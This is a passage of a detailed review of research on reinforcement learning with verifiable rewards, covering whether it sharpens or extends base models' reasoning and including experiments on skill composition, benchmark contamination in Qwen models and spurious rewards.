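If RLVR mainly sharpens a model, some other sharpening method should give similar gains. The trained models still leave plenty of room for sharpening. Yue et al. subtract a trained model's pass@1 from its base model's pass@256 and call the difference the sampling-efficiency gap. It was above 40 points for all six algorithms on the Omni-MATH test problems, and about 21 points on MATH500. A perfect sharpening method would close this gap by solving on the first try every problem the base model solves in 256 attempts, although lucky guesses inflate the base model's score.

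Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get these gains from a base model without changing its weights. They raise the probability of each complete answer to a power and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. With a power of 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. This method needs no verifier or training problems, but it assumes that a model's likely answers tend to be correct.

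The method sharpens the probabilities of complete answers, whereas the usual practice of lowering the temperature sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose a model begins a solution with step A 40% of the time and step B 60% of the time. A allows only one continuation, while B splits evenly between two, so the complete answers have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. Raising the first-step probabilities to the power of 4 and rescaling them makes the model choose B about 84% of the time. Sharpening the complete answers in the same way makes it choose A about 61% of the time, because A leads to the single most likely answer. Karan and Du think this helps with reasoning, where a step can be likely on its own but lead only to continuations that are each unlikely.

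There are too many possible answers to compute the new probabilities exactly, so Karan and Du approximate them by repeated rewriting. The model writes a block of text, then the program picks a random position in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything after it. The program keeps either the old or the new version, using a rule that favours the one to which the base model assigns a higher probability. After several rounds, it moves on to the next block.

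Karan and Du ran their sampler on three base models of up to 7 billion parameters and compared the results with versions of those models trained with GRPO. The sampler nearly matched GRPO's single-attempt accuracy on MATH500, which resembled GRPO's training problems, and could beat it on programming tasks unlike those problems. The sampler's answers also stayed varied, so its pass@k was much higher than the trained model's. This is some of the best evidence for sharpening, because the sampler used only the base model's own probabilities.

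The result doesn't seem to extend to harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, a paper from October 2026, applied the same sampler to Qwen3-4B-Base. On AIME 2025, the sampler scored 13.75%, against 9.58% for ordinary sampling and 13.33% for taking the most likely token each time. On 90 earlier AIME problems, it scored 10%, the same as ordinary sampling, and the share of attempts that gave no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. On problems this hard, the answers a small base model finds most likely are often wrong, so concentrating on them doesn't help. RLVR has an advantage here because its verifier can reward a correct answer even when the model finds it unlikely.

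Sampling of this kind is also slow. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sample Where You Struggle* that most of the rewriting happens where the model had little uncertainty, so they focus on the few uncertain places instead. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that is 7 to 40 times faster and did at least as well in 13 of 16 tests. Even when RLVR adds only sharpening, it is useful in practice because the extra computation is done once, during training, instead of on every question.

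### Limits of large-k comparisons

A large-k comparison is good at exposing sharpening but is a much weaker test of what a base model cannot do. Cai and colleagues calculate that after 256 failed attempts, a model's true success rate on a problem could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Under the idealised formula, sharpening alone can take a problem with that success rate from no solutions in 256 attempts to almost always solved.

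The right-hand ends of the curves are also noisy. Researchers often draw no more attempts than the largest k they report, and at that k the estimator scores each problem 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. AIME has only 30 problems in a year, so one lucky attempt on an otherwise unsolved problem raises the result by 3.3 percentage points.

Pass@k also measures only whether a model solves a problem, so the curves would not show it if a trained model solved the same problems as its base model in a new and better way.

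Most of the experiments used fairly small open models and short training. Chen et al. trained for 140 steps and Yue et al. for up to 450, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. When Yue and colleagues presented their work at NeurIPS 2025, they added a preliminary test of Magistral Medium, a stronger model trained purely by RLVR, and saw the same pattern. But they limited their conclusion to RLVR in the open-source community, which they said "may not yet" have produced anything like AlphaGo's discovery of a new move in Go. Neither they nor the critics discussed here compared R1-Zero with its base model at large k, although DeepSeek has released both. Outsiders can't make this comparison for the leading commercial models because the companies don't release the base models.

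## Whether reinforcement learning can build skills the base model lacks

Suppose a model gets each step of a ten-step solution right 60% of the time, independently of the other steps. It will complete the solution 0.6% of the time. If training raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it will succeed about 35% of the time. With twenty steps, the same improvement raises its success rate from about 1 in 27,000 attempts to 1 in 8. The untrained model would probably fail a twenty-step problem in all of 1,000 attempts, so a pass@k test would count the problem as newly solvable, even though the model has learned no new kind of step.

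RLVR could therefore sharpen a model's steps and widen its coverage at the same time. This could extend even to problems that never earned a reward in training, because RLVR can reinforce the same steps on shorter problems that the model sometimes solves.

### Better steps and longer solutions

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, call this fall in success rate with length the multiplicative barrier. They tested whether RLVR can overcome it using four unusual systems of calculation. In one, each element is three letters, and combining two elements means adding them letter by letter, with A as 0 and the alphabet starting again after Z. For example, A,C,Z combined with B,B,C gives B,D,B. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of 3 to 12 billion parameters with GRPO on single-operation problems only, then tested them on problems with two to five operations.

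Before training, the models failed some test problems in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6% of these at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%. Accuracy also fell with the number of operations roughly as the multiplication predicts. But some models, mainly Llama and Gemma, got worse at single operations they had previously done well.

The base model may already have been able to solve some of these problems. A model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time has a 0.24% chance of solving the whole problem, so 128 attempts will all fail about 73% of the time. Average reward on the single-operation training problems also began near zero, so part of the gain may have come from learning the notation or the required answer format.

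Wang et al. present their result as support for the view that RLVR creates new capabilities, but they also say that training amplifies individual steps, which Yue et al. could mostly accept. The two groups disagree mainly about whether a model already has a solution if it can do every step but almost never completes them all.

The test problems also state which operations to perform, so the model doesn't have to choose the steps, which is a large part of solving most mathematics problems.

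### Teaching the parts and withholding the combination

Yuan and colleagues looked for gains that could not be explained by the model doing individual steps better. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. If func_15 reverses a string and func_16 doubles every letter, then func_16(func_15(cat)) is "ttaacc". Nobody could work out what the functions do from their names, and the functions don't appear in the model's pre-training data.

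Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned all 25 functions separately. The researchers showed it the definitions, collected its correct solutions, and trained it on those solutions with the definitions removed, so it had to remember what each function did. They then split the functions into two sets. In the second stage, the model practised on one set, seeing only the function names and the input string. The tests used the other set, whose functions the model knew but had never practised combining.

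The researchers compared reinforcement learning on single functions, reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, and rejection fine-tuning on pairs. In rejection fine-tuning, a model generates answers and then learns to imitate the correct ones.

| Second-stage training | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Accuracy on unseen triples |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
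| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The model trained on single functions applied them correctly about 90% of the time. If combining functions required only applying each one correctly, the model should have solved about 81% of pairs and 73% of triples. It failed on most pairs, so it must have lacked some ability to combine the functions. Reinforcement learning on pairs supplied much of that ability. The model also improved on longer chains than it had practised, with accuracy on chains of four rising from 1% to about 15%.

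This seems to conflict with Wang's result, where practice on single operations was enough, but the difference probably comes from the tasks. Wang's problems repeat one kind of operation, and any model trained on a lot of arithmetic can work through a long sum. Yuan's problems require the model to recall and apply one hidden rule, then apply another to the result. Like Yuan, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but practice on separate skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

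Yuan et al. also found that the ability carried over to Countdown, a task in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. A model that had learned the basic Countdown skills, but had practised combining only string functions, reached 35% on harder Countdown problems. After training on pairs of functions, the model was also less likely to ignore a function or misread how the functions fitted together, and 55% of its remaining failures came from getting a single function wrong.

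Reinforcement learning substantially raised pass@k on difficult combinations where the starting model's pass@k was near zero. Yuan et al. suspect that Yue's team saw no such gain because their base models could already solve most of the benchmark problems given enough attempts, which left little to learn. That may explain part of the difference, but not why the trained models in Yue's experiments could no longer solve some problems that the base models could.

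Llama had surely seen nested functions in computer code, however, so the experiment can't show that it learned the general idea of combining functions from reinforcement learning. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, avoided this problem by pre-training a small model on chains of symbol-rewriting rules, so they knew everything it had seen. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, the model could solve new problems that the pre-trained version rarely solved even with far more attempts. Rejection fine-tuning helped at first and then levelled off, much as it had in Yuan's experiment.

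Some combinations of skills remain harder to learn than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, sorted Countdown solutions by their structure. Reinforcement learning helped the model with larger sets of numbers and with structures it had not seen in training. The model learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones, and it stayed weak on expressions like a − (b × (c + d)), where the nesting is on the right. One likely reason is that a model writing from left to right must choose the first number before working out the rest.

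### What the model needs to know first

In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model lacks one of the skills a task combines. They invented biographies for thousands of people and separated the skill of recalling a fact learned in training from that of reading a new fact in the prompt. A question that requires both might ask what the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor does for a living. The prompt names the editor, and the model has to recall the partner and the partner's occupation.

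The main experiments used Qwen-2.5-1.5B. A model given supervised fine-tuning on questions that combined two skills scored 90% on familiar kinds of question, but only 18% when a question involved a relation, such as "advisor", that had appeared in no training question. A model fine-tuned on the two skills separately scored 35% and 24% respectively. After both models were trained with reinforcement learning on the same combined questions, the one that had learned the skills separately nearly doubled its accuracy, while the other gained almost nothing. Models that had learned only one of the skills also generalised poorly.

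The two models also differed in pass@k. After reinforcement learning, the model that started with the separate skills kept a clear lead over its starting point even at 512 attempts. For the model first trained on combined questions, the lead had disappeared by about 32 attempts. The algorithm, reward and questions were the same in both cases, so the starting model determined whether reinforcement learning widened coverage or only made answers the model could already reach more likely.

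The model with both separate skills already answered about a third of the familiar combined questions before reinforcement learning, so these results don't show composition appearing from nothing. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested a model that started with less ability to combine skills. It could solve two types of algebra problem separately, and then had reinforcement learning on chains of three to five such problems. The model improved a great deal if its earlier fine-tuning had included some chains of two, but did not improve at all without them.

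The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan's result, where the model had no fine-tuning on combinations. The length of the training problems may explain the difference. Yuan's model practised on pairs, which it could probably solve occasionally. The other model practised on problems of three to five steps, which a model that has never combined two steps has little chance of solving. If it always failed, it had no correct answers to learn from.

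### When every attempt fails

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, found a way to train a model on problems it had never solved. They based the problems on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The model had to write a factory as a program in a language the researchers invented. A typical task was to accept every robot whose tape contained a certain sequence of colours and reject the others.

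Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 test problems in one family of these problems. Those 12,800 failures suggest an average success rate below about 1 in 4,000. Ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only programs that passed every test, did not improve the model.

The researchers then gave partial credit, rewarding each program by the share of tests it passed. Training with this reward alone also stalled after about 100 steps, with almost no fully correct programs. They then continued training from that point with the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of the model's programs passed every test, but then the success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Sun et al. call this grokking, a term for when a network generalises abruptly after a long period of apparently useless training.

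The model may have been learning during the flat stretch. Each training step included 768 attempts, 16 on each of 48 problems. If 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeded, about half of the steps would contain a success, and GRPO gives a lone success in a group of 16 a large advantage. These successes could build on each other for a long time before the improvement showed on a graph.

This is some of the strongest evidence that RLVR can take a model beyond what it could do before. The model received no example solutions, so this was not distillation. However, it needed more information than a verdict of right or wrong, and most mathematics problems have no equivalent of a set of tests that a half-correct answer can partly pass.

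Even with partial credit, the model never wrote a fully correct program for a harder family of Manufactoria problems. On the first family, practice on easier problems could replace partial credit, but only if they were the right kind. Practice on recognising colour patterns prepared the model for the target problems, while practice on about equally difficult problems that treated the colours as binary numbers did not.

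Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied easier problems in more detail. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a star-shaped network, with ten branches of ten points each leading out from the centre, and asked it to write the path from the centre to a given tip. It never succeeded. A model that could follow a branch without mistakes would succeed one time in ten by choosing branches at random, so Qwen's difficulty was not only in finding the right branch.

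Ordinary reinforcement learning failed, as expected, and so did three methods meant to help when rewards are rare. Two of them give credit to individual steps, and the third encourages at least one success among several attempts. The first two credit a step if it raises the chance of finishing correctly, but if no continuation ever succeeds, that chance is always zero and no step earns credit. Prakash and Buvanesh also tried using a stronger model to judge the steps. This produced useful-looking rewards about half the time, but the model they were training degenerated into repeating words and characters.

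Adding an equal number of easier networks, with five branches of five points, solved the problem without changing the training algorithm. A model trained only on these easier networks could solve about 65% of the hard ones. Even easier networks did not help by themselves. A model trained on networks with only two branches learned to try two and then answer, while one trained on branches of only two points learned to look up the answer directly and never backtrack. Training on a mixture of all the difficulties also worked, so a developer doesn't need to know in advance which problems will help.

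A model that fails every attempt at a task before training may therefore still learn the skill through reinforcement learning, but it needs another task that uses the missing procedure and that it sometimes solves. Prakash and Buvanesh tested only this one kind of puzzle, and they acknowledge that mathematics and programming may behave differently.

### When the reward points the right way

Even when some attempts succeed, a reward for the final answer may not favour the correct steps. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, worked out a condition for this in a simplified model of RLVR. Their imaginary language model has a fixed list of operations and chooses one at each step. Training can change how often it chooses each operation, but not the operations themselves. For each operation at each step, they define the task-advantage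 ratio:

ρ = P(success | the model chooses this operation) / P(success | it chooses another)

The expected update is proportional to 1 − 1/ρ, multiplied by a positive factor that depends on how often the model chooses the operation. Training therefore makes the operation more common if ρ is greater than 1 and rarer if ρ is less than 1. If ρ is above 1 by some fixed margin for every correct choice and below 1 for every wrong choice, the number of updates needed grows roughly with the square of the solution's length, which is manageable.

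Many ordinary problems probably meet this condition, because a mistake usually lowers the chance of a correct answer without reducing it to zero. If a model recovers from a given mistake 80% of the time, the correct choice has a ratio of 1/0.8 = 1.25, however long the solution is.

Parity problems show how the condition can nearly fail. The input is a row of numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of a hidden selection of them, which the model has to learn. Any wrong selection still gives the right answer half the time, so a correct decision about one number helps only if all the other decisions are correct too. If the model starts by guessing, a correct decision about one of d numbers makes a reward 1 + 1/2^(d−1) times as likely as a wrong decision does. For 20 numbers, that advantage is about 1 in 524,000, so training takes impractically long even though the model gets rewards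 on about half of its attempts.

A poor starting model can also send training in the wrong direction. In another of their examples, the input is 1 or 2 with equal probability and the model writes two more digits. The verifier always accepts 1,1, but it also accepts 2,2 when the input is 1. Let p be the model's initial chance of writing a 1 at each step. If it starts with a 1, it succeeds with probability p, because it needs another 1. If it starts with a 2, it succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2, because it needs another 2 and the right input. The correct choice has the advantage only if

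p > (1 − p)/2, that is, p > 1/3

Above one third, training leads to perfect accuracy, but below it the model ends up always writing 2,2 and is right half the time. Both models began with every operation they needed and received rewards from the start.

The mathematics leaves out the difficulty of finding a first success, which stopped Sun's and Prakash's models. Barzilai et al. train only on successful attempts and assume that the model keeps trying until it gets one. They count the updates but not the attempts needed to find a first success, and the number of attempts may be enormous. The theory also assumes that training never changes the operations, so it can't describe a model that learns a new one.

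### Qu's framework

Qu sorts cases like these into amplification, composition and acquisition by asking whether the base model ever writes a complete solution and whether it can carry out every step. Acquisition means learning a missing step, and Qu expects reinforcement learning to fail at it.

If this is right, the base and trained models' pass@k curves should meet when reinforcement learning amplifies existing skills and stay apart when it composes them. Where a step is missing, teaching that step first, for example by supervised fine-tuning, should solve the problem. Cheng's experiments fit this well. The curves met for one starting model and stayed apart for the other, and removing one of the two skills prevented most of the gain.

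But a model can master every part of a skill and still fail to combine them. Qu found this in tests on small models, and Yuan's model, which was 90% accurate on single functions, still failed at most pairs. The successful experiments also gave the model a task that rewarded combining the parts and that it could sometimes complete. Yuan used pairs of functions, and Prakash and Buvanesh used networks of moderate size. Barzilai's ratio also requires that the correct steps raise the chance of a reward, which neither of Qu's questions covers.

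The boundaries between the cases are also not sharp, because whether a model "ever" writes a complete solution depends on how many attempts the researcher samples. Sun's model belongs under amplification if it would have succeeded once in 100,000 tries, and under composition if it would not. These two possibilities are hard to tell apart, but the difference hardly matters for training because ordinary GRPO fails in both cases.

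### Whether composition counts as new reasoning

Yuan et al. think combining existing skills counts as learning a new one. They rely on a 1982 theory by Anderson, in which people acquire new skills by combining old ones and practising the combination until it becomes a single skill. A child who knows the multiplication tables and can add may still be unable to do long multiplication. Most people would say the child learns something new when a teacher shows them the method, and would be more impressed if the child worked it out after being told only which answers were right.

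The opposing view is that the important knowledge came from earlier training. In each of these experiments, the model already had the operations or could work them out from instructions in the prompt, and reinforcement learning found an order for using them. If pre-training supplies everything except the order, it still limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, but that limit allows many more solutions than the base model writes by itself.

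Calling a skill a recombination of old parts means little unless the parts are specified beforehand. Any text a model writes combines tokens it could already write, so even a revolutionary proof is composition at the level of tokens. The controlled experiments avoid this problem by fixing the parts in advance. In these experiments, composition passes the coverage test because the trained model solves problems that the earlier model can't solve in any practical number of attempts. It seems reasonable to call that a new ability, as long as this doesn't imply that the model invented a new kind of step.

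The evidence that reinforcement learning teaches models to invent new kinds of solution is much weaker. *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics problems by some of the Manufactoria researchers, tests separately whether models can combine known skills and whether they can find a different approach. Reinforcement learning made models much better at individual skills, often raising accuracy above 69%. It rarely helped them combine two skills they had practised separately, and their accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings. Yuan et al. attribute the poor results on combinations to training that never rewarded combining skills.

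Sun et al. had more success getting a model to combine skills when it wrote programs that simulate bouncing balls than when it did mathematics. After practice on separate features, such as a moving box or gravity, the model wrote programs that combined two of them correctly 60–70% of the time, up from almost never before training. The researchers think programming was easier because a programmer can often join two pieces of code without a new idea. But the model's success rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of insight, such as recognising special starting conditions under which the ball repeats its path forever.

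### From synthetic tasks to large systems

Most of these experiments used artificial problems and fairly small models, with at most 12 billion parameters. Artificial problems let researchers know exactly which parts a model has learned and keep the combinations out of its training data. But they also make composition look simpler than it is. A string function has a fixed definition and an obvious place in the chain, while a mathematician has to decide which of many partly relevant facts to use and may not know what the steps are.

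*Composition-RL* (2026) uses a setup closer to ordinary practice, joining existing problems so that the answer to one becomes part of the next. Models of 4 to 30 billion parameters did better on chains of three problems after reinforcement learning on joined pairs than after reinforcement learning on the original problems. Average accuracy was 69% rather than 40% for the 4-billion-parameter model, and 78% rather than 58% for the 30-billion-parameter model. This suggests that the benefit of practising combinations isn't limited to invented functions or very small models. But the models trained on the original problems already solved a large share of the chains, so the result provides little evidence about coverage.

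The largest models may be either more or less likely than smaller ones to gain new skills from reinforcement learning. Pre-training on more text gives them more skills to combine, and developers who train them on problems of varied difficulty may include the easier problems that Prakash and Buvanesh found necessary. But these models have also already seen many of the useful combinations, so reinforcement learning may more often strengthen existing skills than combine them into new ones. Sun et al. add that a hard problem in a large, mixed collection comes up too rarely to get the hundreds or thousands of training steps it may need. To find out how often reinforcement learning builds new skills, researchers would need to know what the model had learned before that training began.

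## How much of the gain was already in the training data

Developers rarely publish the text they use for pre-training, so researchers usually have to infer from a model's behaviour what it had already learned. This matters most for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, because a large share of the research on RLVR, including much of the work on coverage, starts from them. Their scores may rise because they had already memorised the test problems, or because RLVR only brings out a habit they picked up in pre-training, and neither has much to do with learning to reason.

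### Memorised test problems

One problem in MATH500 asks how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2^24 a perfect nth power. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B only the opening words, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The model completed the question word for word and then answered it correctly. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question. Nobody could deduce 2^24 from that opening, so Qwen had almost certainly seen the problem before.

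Wu et al. repeated the test on six benchmarks. They gave each model the first 60% of every problem and counted how often it reproduced the rest exactly.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-14B-Base | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 43.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (American school competitions) | 42.2% | 48.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 33.3% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
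| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen models could complete many older problems but none of the newest ones. They hardly ever completed problems from Minerva, even though it dates from 2022, so old benchmarks are not always memorised.

Qwen could often answer the truncated problems too. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 72.2% of the MATH500 problems correctly when given the complete text, and 41.2% when given only the first 40% of each problem. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 43.6% to 7.4%. On AIME 2024, the Qwen model got four of the 30 problems right whether it was given all of each problem or less than half. On AIME 2025, it got five right from the complete problems and none from the first 40%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that the Qwen2.5-Math technical report acknowledges possible contamination from MATH.

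This finding concerns the Qwen family and certain benchmarks rather than reinforcement learning itself, but it complicates comparisons of base and trained models over many attempts. A base model that has memorised a solution will probably produce it eventually, so its coverage looks wider than its reasoning alone could make it, which biases the comparison towards the sharpening view. Karan and Du's sampler may have benefited in the same way on MATH500, since a method that favours a model's most likely answers also favours memorised ones. Memorisation is a less likely explanation for Yue's result on Minerva, where the base model also overtook the trained one, although Wu et al. didn't test the 32-billion-parameter model that Yue used there.

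### Rewards that carry no information

If training only brings out what a model already knows, it may work without information about which answers are correct. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the usual reward with progressively worse ones. The model scored 49.4% on MATH500 before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH500, in points |
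|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss decided) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The gain from rewarding wrong answers is easier to explain than the gain from rewarding at random. The wrong answers were ones the model often gave, so many were close to the correct answer, and a solution that reached one could be mostly sound. A random reward gives a correct attempt a negative advantage as often as a positive one.

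Shao et al. tested ten models and found that random or incorrect rewards almost never improved the Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however, gained 10.2 points on AIME 2024 from random rewards, compared with 15.3 from correct ones. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model, rewards that ignored the correct answers changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

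Part of the MATH500 gain also comes from the low starting score. Wu et al. found that the untrained model scored 50.6% with Qwen's official chat template, the fixed text normally placed around a user's question, and 72.2% without it. Shao's model started at 49.4% with the official system prompt and reached 70.8% after training with rewards assigned by coin toss. Random rewards therefore raised the score about as much as leaving out the template did. Correct rewards took the model to 78.5%, about 29 points above its starting score but only about 6 above the best untrained score.

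Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar complaint about several papers on reinforcement learning. They argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat the original model when it is given a few worked examples or asked to think step by step, since neither requires training.

### Why random rewards can help

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, the model did this in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. It was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28% when it didn't. After training with random rewards, it wrote code in up to 95.6% of its answers. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this change alone would have raised the overall score by about 10 points, nearly half of the gain.

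Prompting had a similar effect. When the researchers made the model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, and even the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B fell from 41.6% to 22.2%. Writing code helps only a model that has learned to do it well, which probably explains much of the difference between model families.

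It remains unclear why random rewards strengthen a habit instead of pushing the model in no particular direction. Shao et al. think the cause is GRPO's limit on how much one update can change a token's probability. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.85 and the limit is 20%. If random updates push the token below 0.68, GRPO blocks further decreases but still allows increases. The upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so GRPO never blocks increases. A token that starts at 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6 and can cross either, so it has no such advantage. Over many updates, the model does more of what it was already likely to do.

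When Shao et al. removed the limit, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance, but the runs without it varied a lot, and some improved by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that the bias is too small to explain the gains, and reports gains from random rewards on models outside the Qwen family. It attributes the gains to the model's starting accuracy instead. A model that is usually right produces few wrong answers that could be rewarded at random, so random training does it less harm.

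Wu et al. think memorisation is the main cause. To test this, they generated arithmetic problems of up to 20 operations that could not have been in anyone's training data, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on those with five or ten operations. Because the answers often had many decimal places, a model was almost never exactly right, so the reward rose as its answer got closer. Correct rewards steadily improved performance. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains that faded on the longer problems, and inverted rewards made performance collapse.

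After training with correct rewards, the model also beat the best of 16 attempts it made before that training. This suggests that RLVR can do more than retrieve a stored answer, though 16 attempts is a small number and the graded reward gave the model more information than the usual right-or-wrong reward. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not beat its best-of-16 score.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorised answers inside the model. As they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with incorrect rewards, it became better at predicting the answers to MATH500 problems but worse at predicting the text as a whole. Llama and OLMo got worse at both. They then copied internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, from a version trained on spurious rewards into the original model, one layer at a time. This restored much of the trained model's accuracy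 up to layer 20, but the effect dropped sharply at layer 21. They conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of a memorised answer and that later layers adapt to it. Llama showed no such pattern.

The difference between Qwen and Llama is evidence that something specific to Qwen's training is involved. But Yan et al. treated a problem as memorised if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what they set out to show. A model that only started writing code more often would also turn wrong answers into right ones. They also treated Minerva as contaminated because its scores changed so much, although Wu's models could complete hardly any of its problems. On LiveMathBench, which they regard as clean, scores rose slightly, and the same problems improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan et al. suggest that the model had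 learned to lay out its solutions better.

Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because random rewards sometimes help on new problems too. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its pre-training and trained them on newly generated school arithmetic problems, using either correct or random rewards. Early in pre-training, neither kind helped. At the end of the main pre-training stage, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. Correct rewards raised this by an average of 79.5 percentage points, and random ones by only 4.3. The developers then trained the model on a smaller, carefully chosen set of data, in a stage called mid-training. Shortly after this stage began, random rewards alone raised accuracy from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points.

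That average depended heavily on luck, since four of the eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5% and produced most of the gain. Across twelve versions of the model from mid-training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points in only three. This may also help explain why Shao et al. saw no benefit in the finished OLMo model.

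Mao et al. then separated the effect of the starting model from that of the quality of its answers. They collected one set of answers, gave them random rewards, and trained two versions of OLMo on them. The version from mid-training gained more on average than the one from the end of pre-training, whichever of the two had written the answers. Both versions had the same answers rewarded, so the account in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, which depends on how many wrong answers get rewarded, can't explain the difference.

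In one experiment, the training questions were strings of random tokens. When an ordinary instruction to solve a maths problem came before the tokens, the best of 32 runs raised the model's score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. The random tokens contained no mathematics to learn, and the rewards didn't depend on the answers, so the successful runs must have brought out something the model could already do. The researchers admit that this might be quite superficial, such as choosing the next token more reliably.

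*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the rival explanations and leaves the question open, because the studies used different models, prompts and limits on updates. The explanations are also compatible. Random training may strengthen whatever a model already tends to do, and for Qwen on MATH500 that could include both writing code and recalling answers.

Correct rewards may also work in other ways. In Shao's experiments, they too made Qwen write more code at first, but the amount fell as its answers in ordinary language became more accurate. The model still improved when the researchers rewarded only correct answers that contained no Python. When applied to OLMo at the end of its main pre-training, correct rewards were far more effective than random ones, so the improvement must have depended on the information in the correct rewards.

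### Habits from pre-training

Training can bring out habits other than writing code. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied four that are common among good human problem-solvers: checking a result (verification), abandoning an approach that isn't working (backtracking), setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the desired answer (backward chaining). They trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown with the same reinforcement learning procedure. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already showed all four habits, while Llama mostly lacked them.

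The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on worked examples that contained the habits. After the same reinforcement learning, it matched or exceeded Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones if they showed the habits, so Llama hadn't simply copied good solutions. Gandhi et al. got a similar result by further pre-training Llama on mathematical web pages, chosen and rewritten to contain more of these habits.

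This is better evidence than a comparison of finished models, because the researchers changed the habits and saw the effect of reinforcement learning change with them. It supports the idea that reinforcement learning depends on what a model does beforehand. In this case, ordinary training did not supply the missing habits. But the experiment used two small models and one game, so it can't show that a longer or more varied run would also fail.

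Because the exact training data of Qwen and Llama was unknown, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pre-trained their own models for *Echo Chamber*, with up to about a billion parameters, on different mixtures of public data. Some of the mathematics data contained solutions written as short Python programs, and some contained solutions in ordinary language. After pre-training, a model would use several of these formats. Reinforcement learning quickly made one format dominate, usually the one that had been most accurate, and accuracy rose at the same time.

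Shao's Qwen model behaved in much the same way, but Zhao et al. could trace each format to the data it came from. With the same data, smaller models tended to settle on code and larger ones on ordinary language, so the data mixture alone didn't determine which format prevailed. Training on easier problems also improved performance on harder ones, which suggests that the models learned more than a preferred format. Because Zhao et al. used several training algorithms and controlled the data, their results are more direct evidence about reinforcement learning in general than those from Qwen alone, though their models were tiny by current standards.

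In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to make base models reason like reasoning models without changing their weights. They sorted the steps in reasoning models' chains of thought into types, such as checking a result or trying another approach. For each type, they found a direction in the base model's activations that made it write that kind of step. As the base model solved problems, they pushed its activations in the matching direction when such a step was due.

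In the best case, steering a base model on only 12% of tokens closed 91% of the gap between it and a reasoning model. For example, if the base model scored 50% and the reasoning model 80%, the steered base model would score about 77%. The tests covered three base models and four reasoning models on GSM8K and MATH500.

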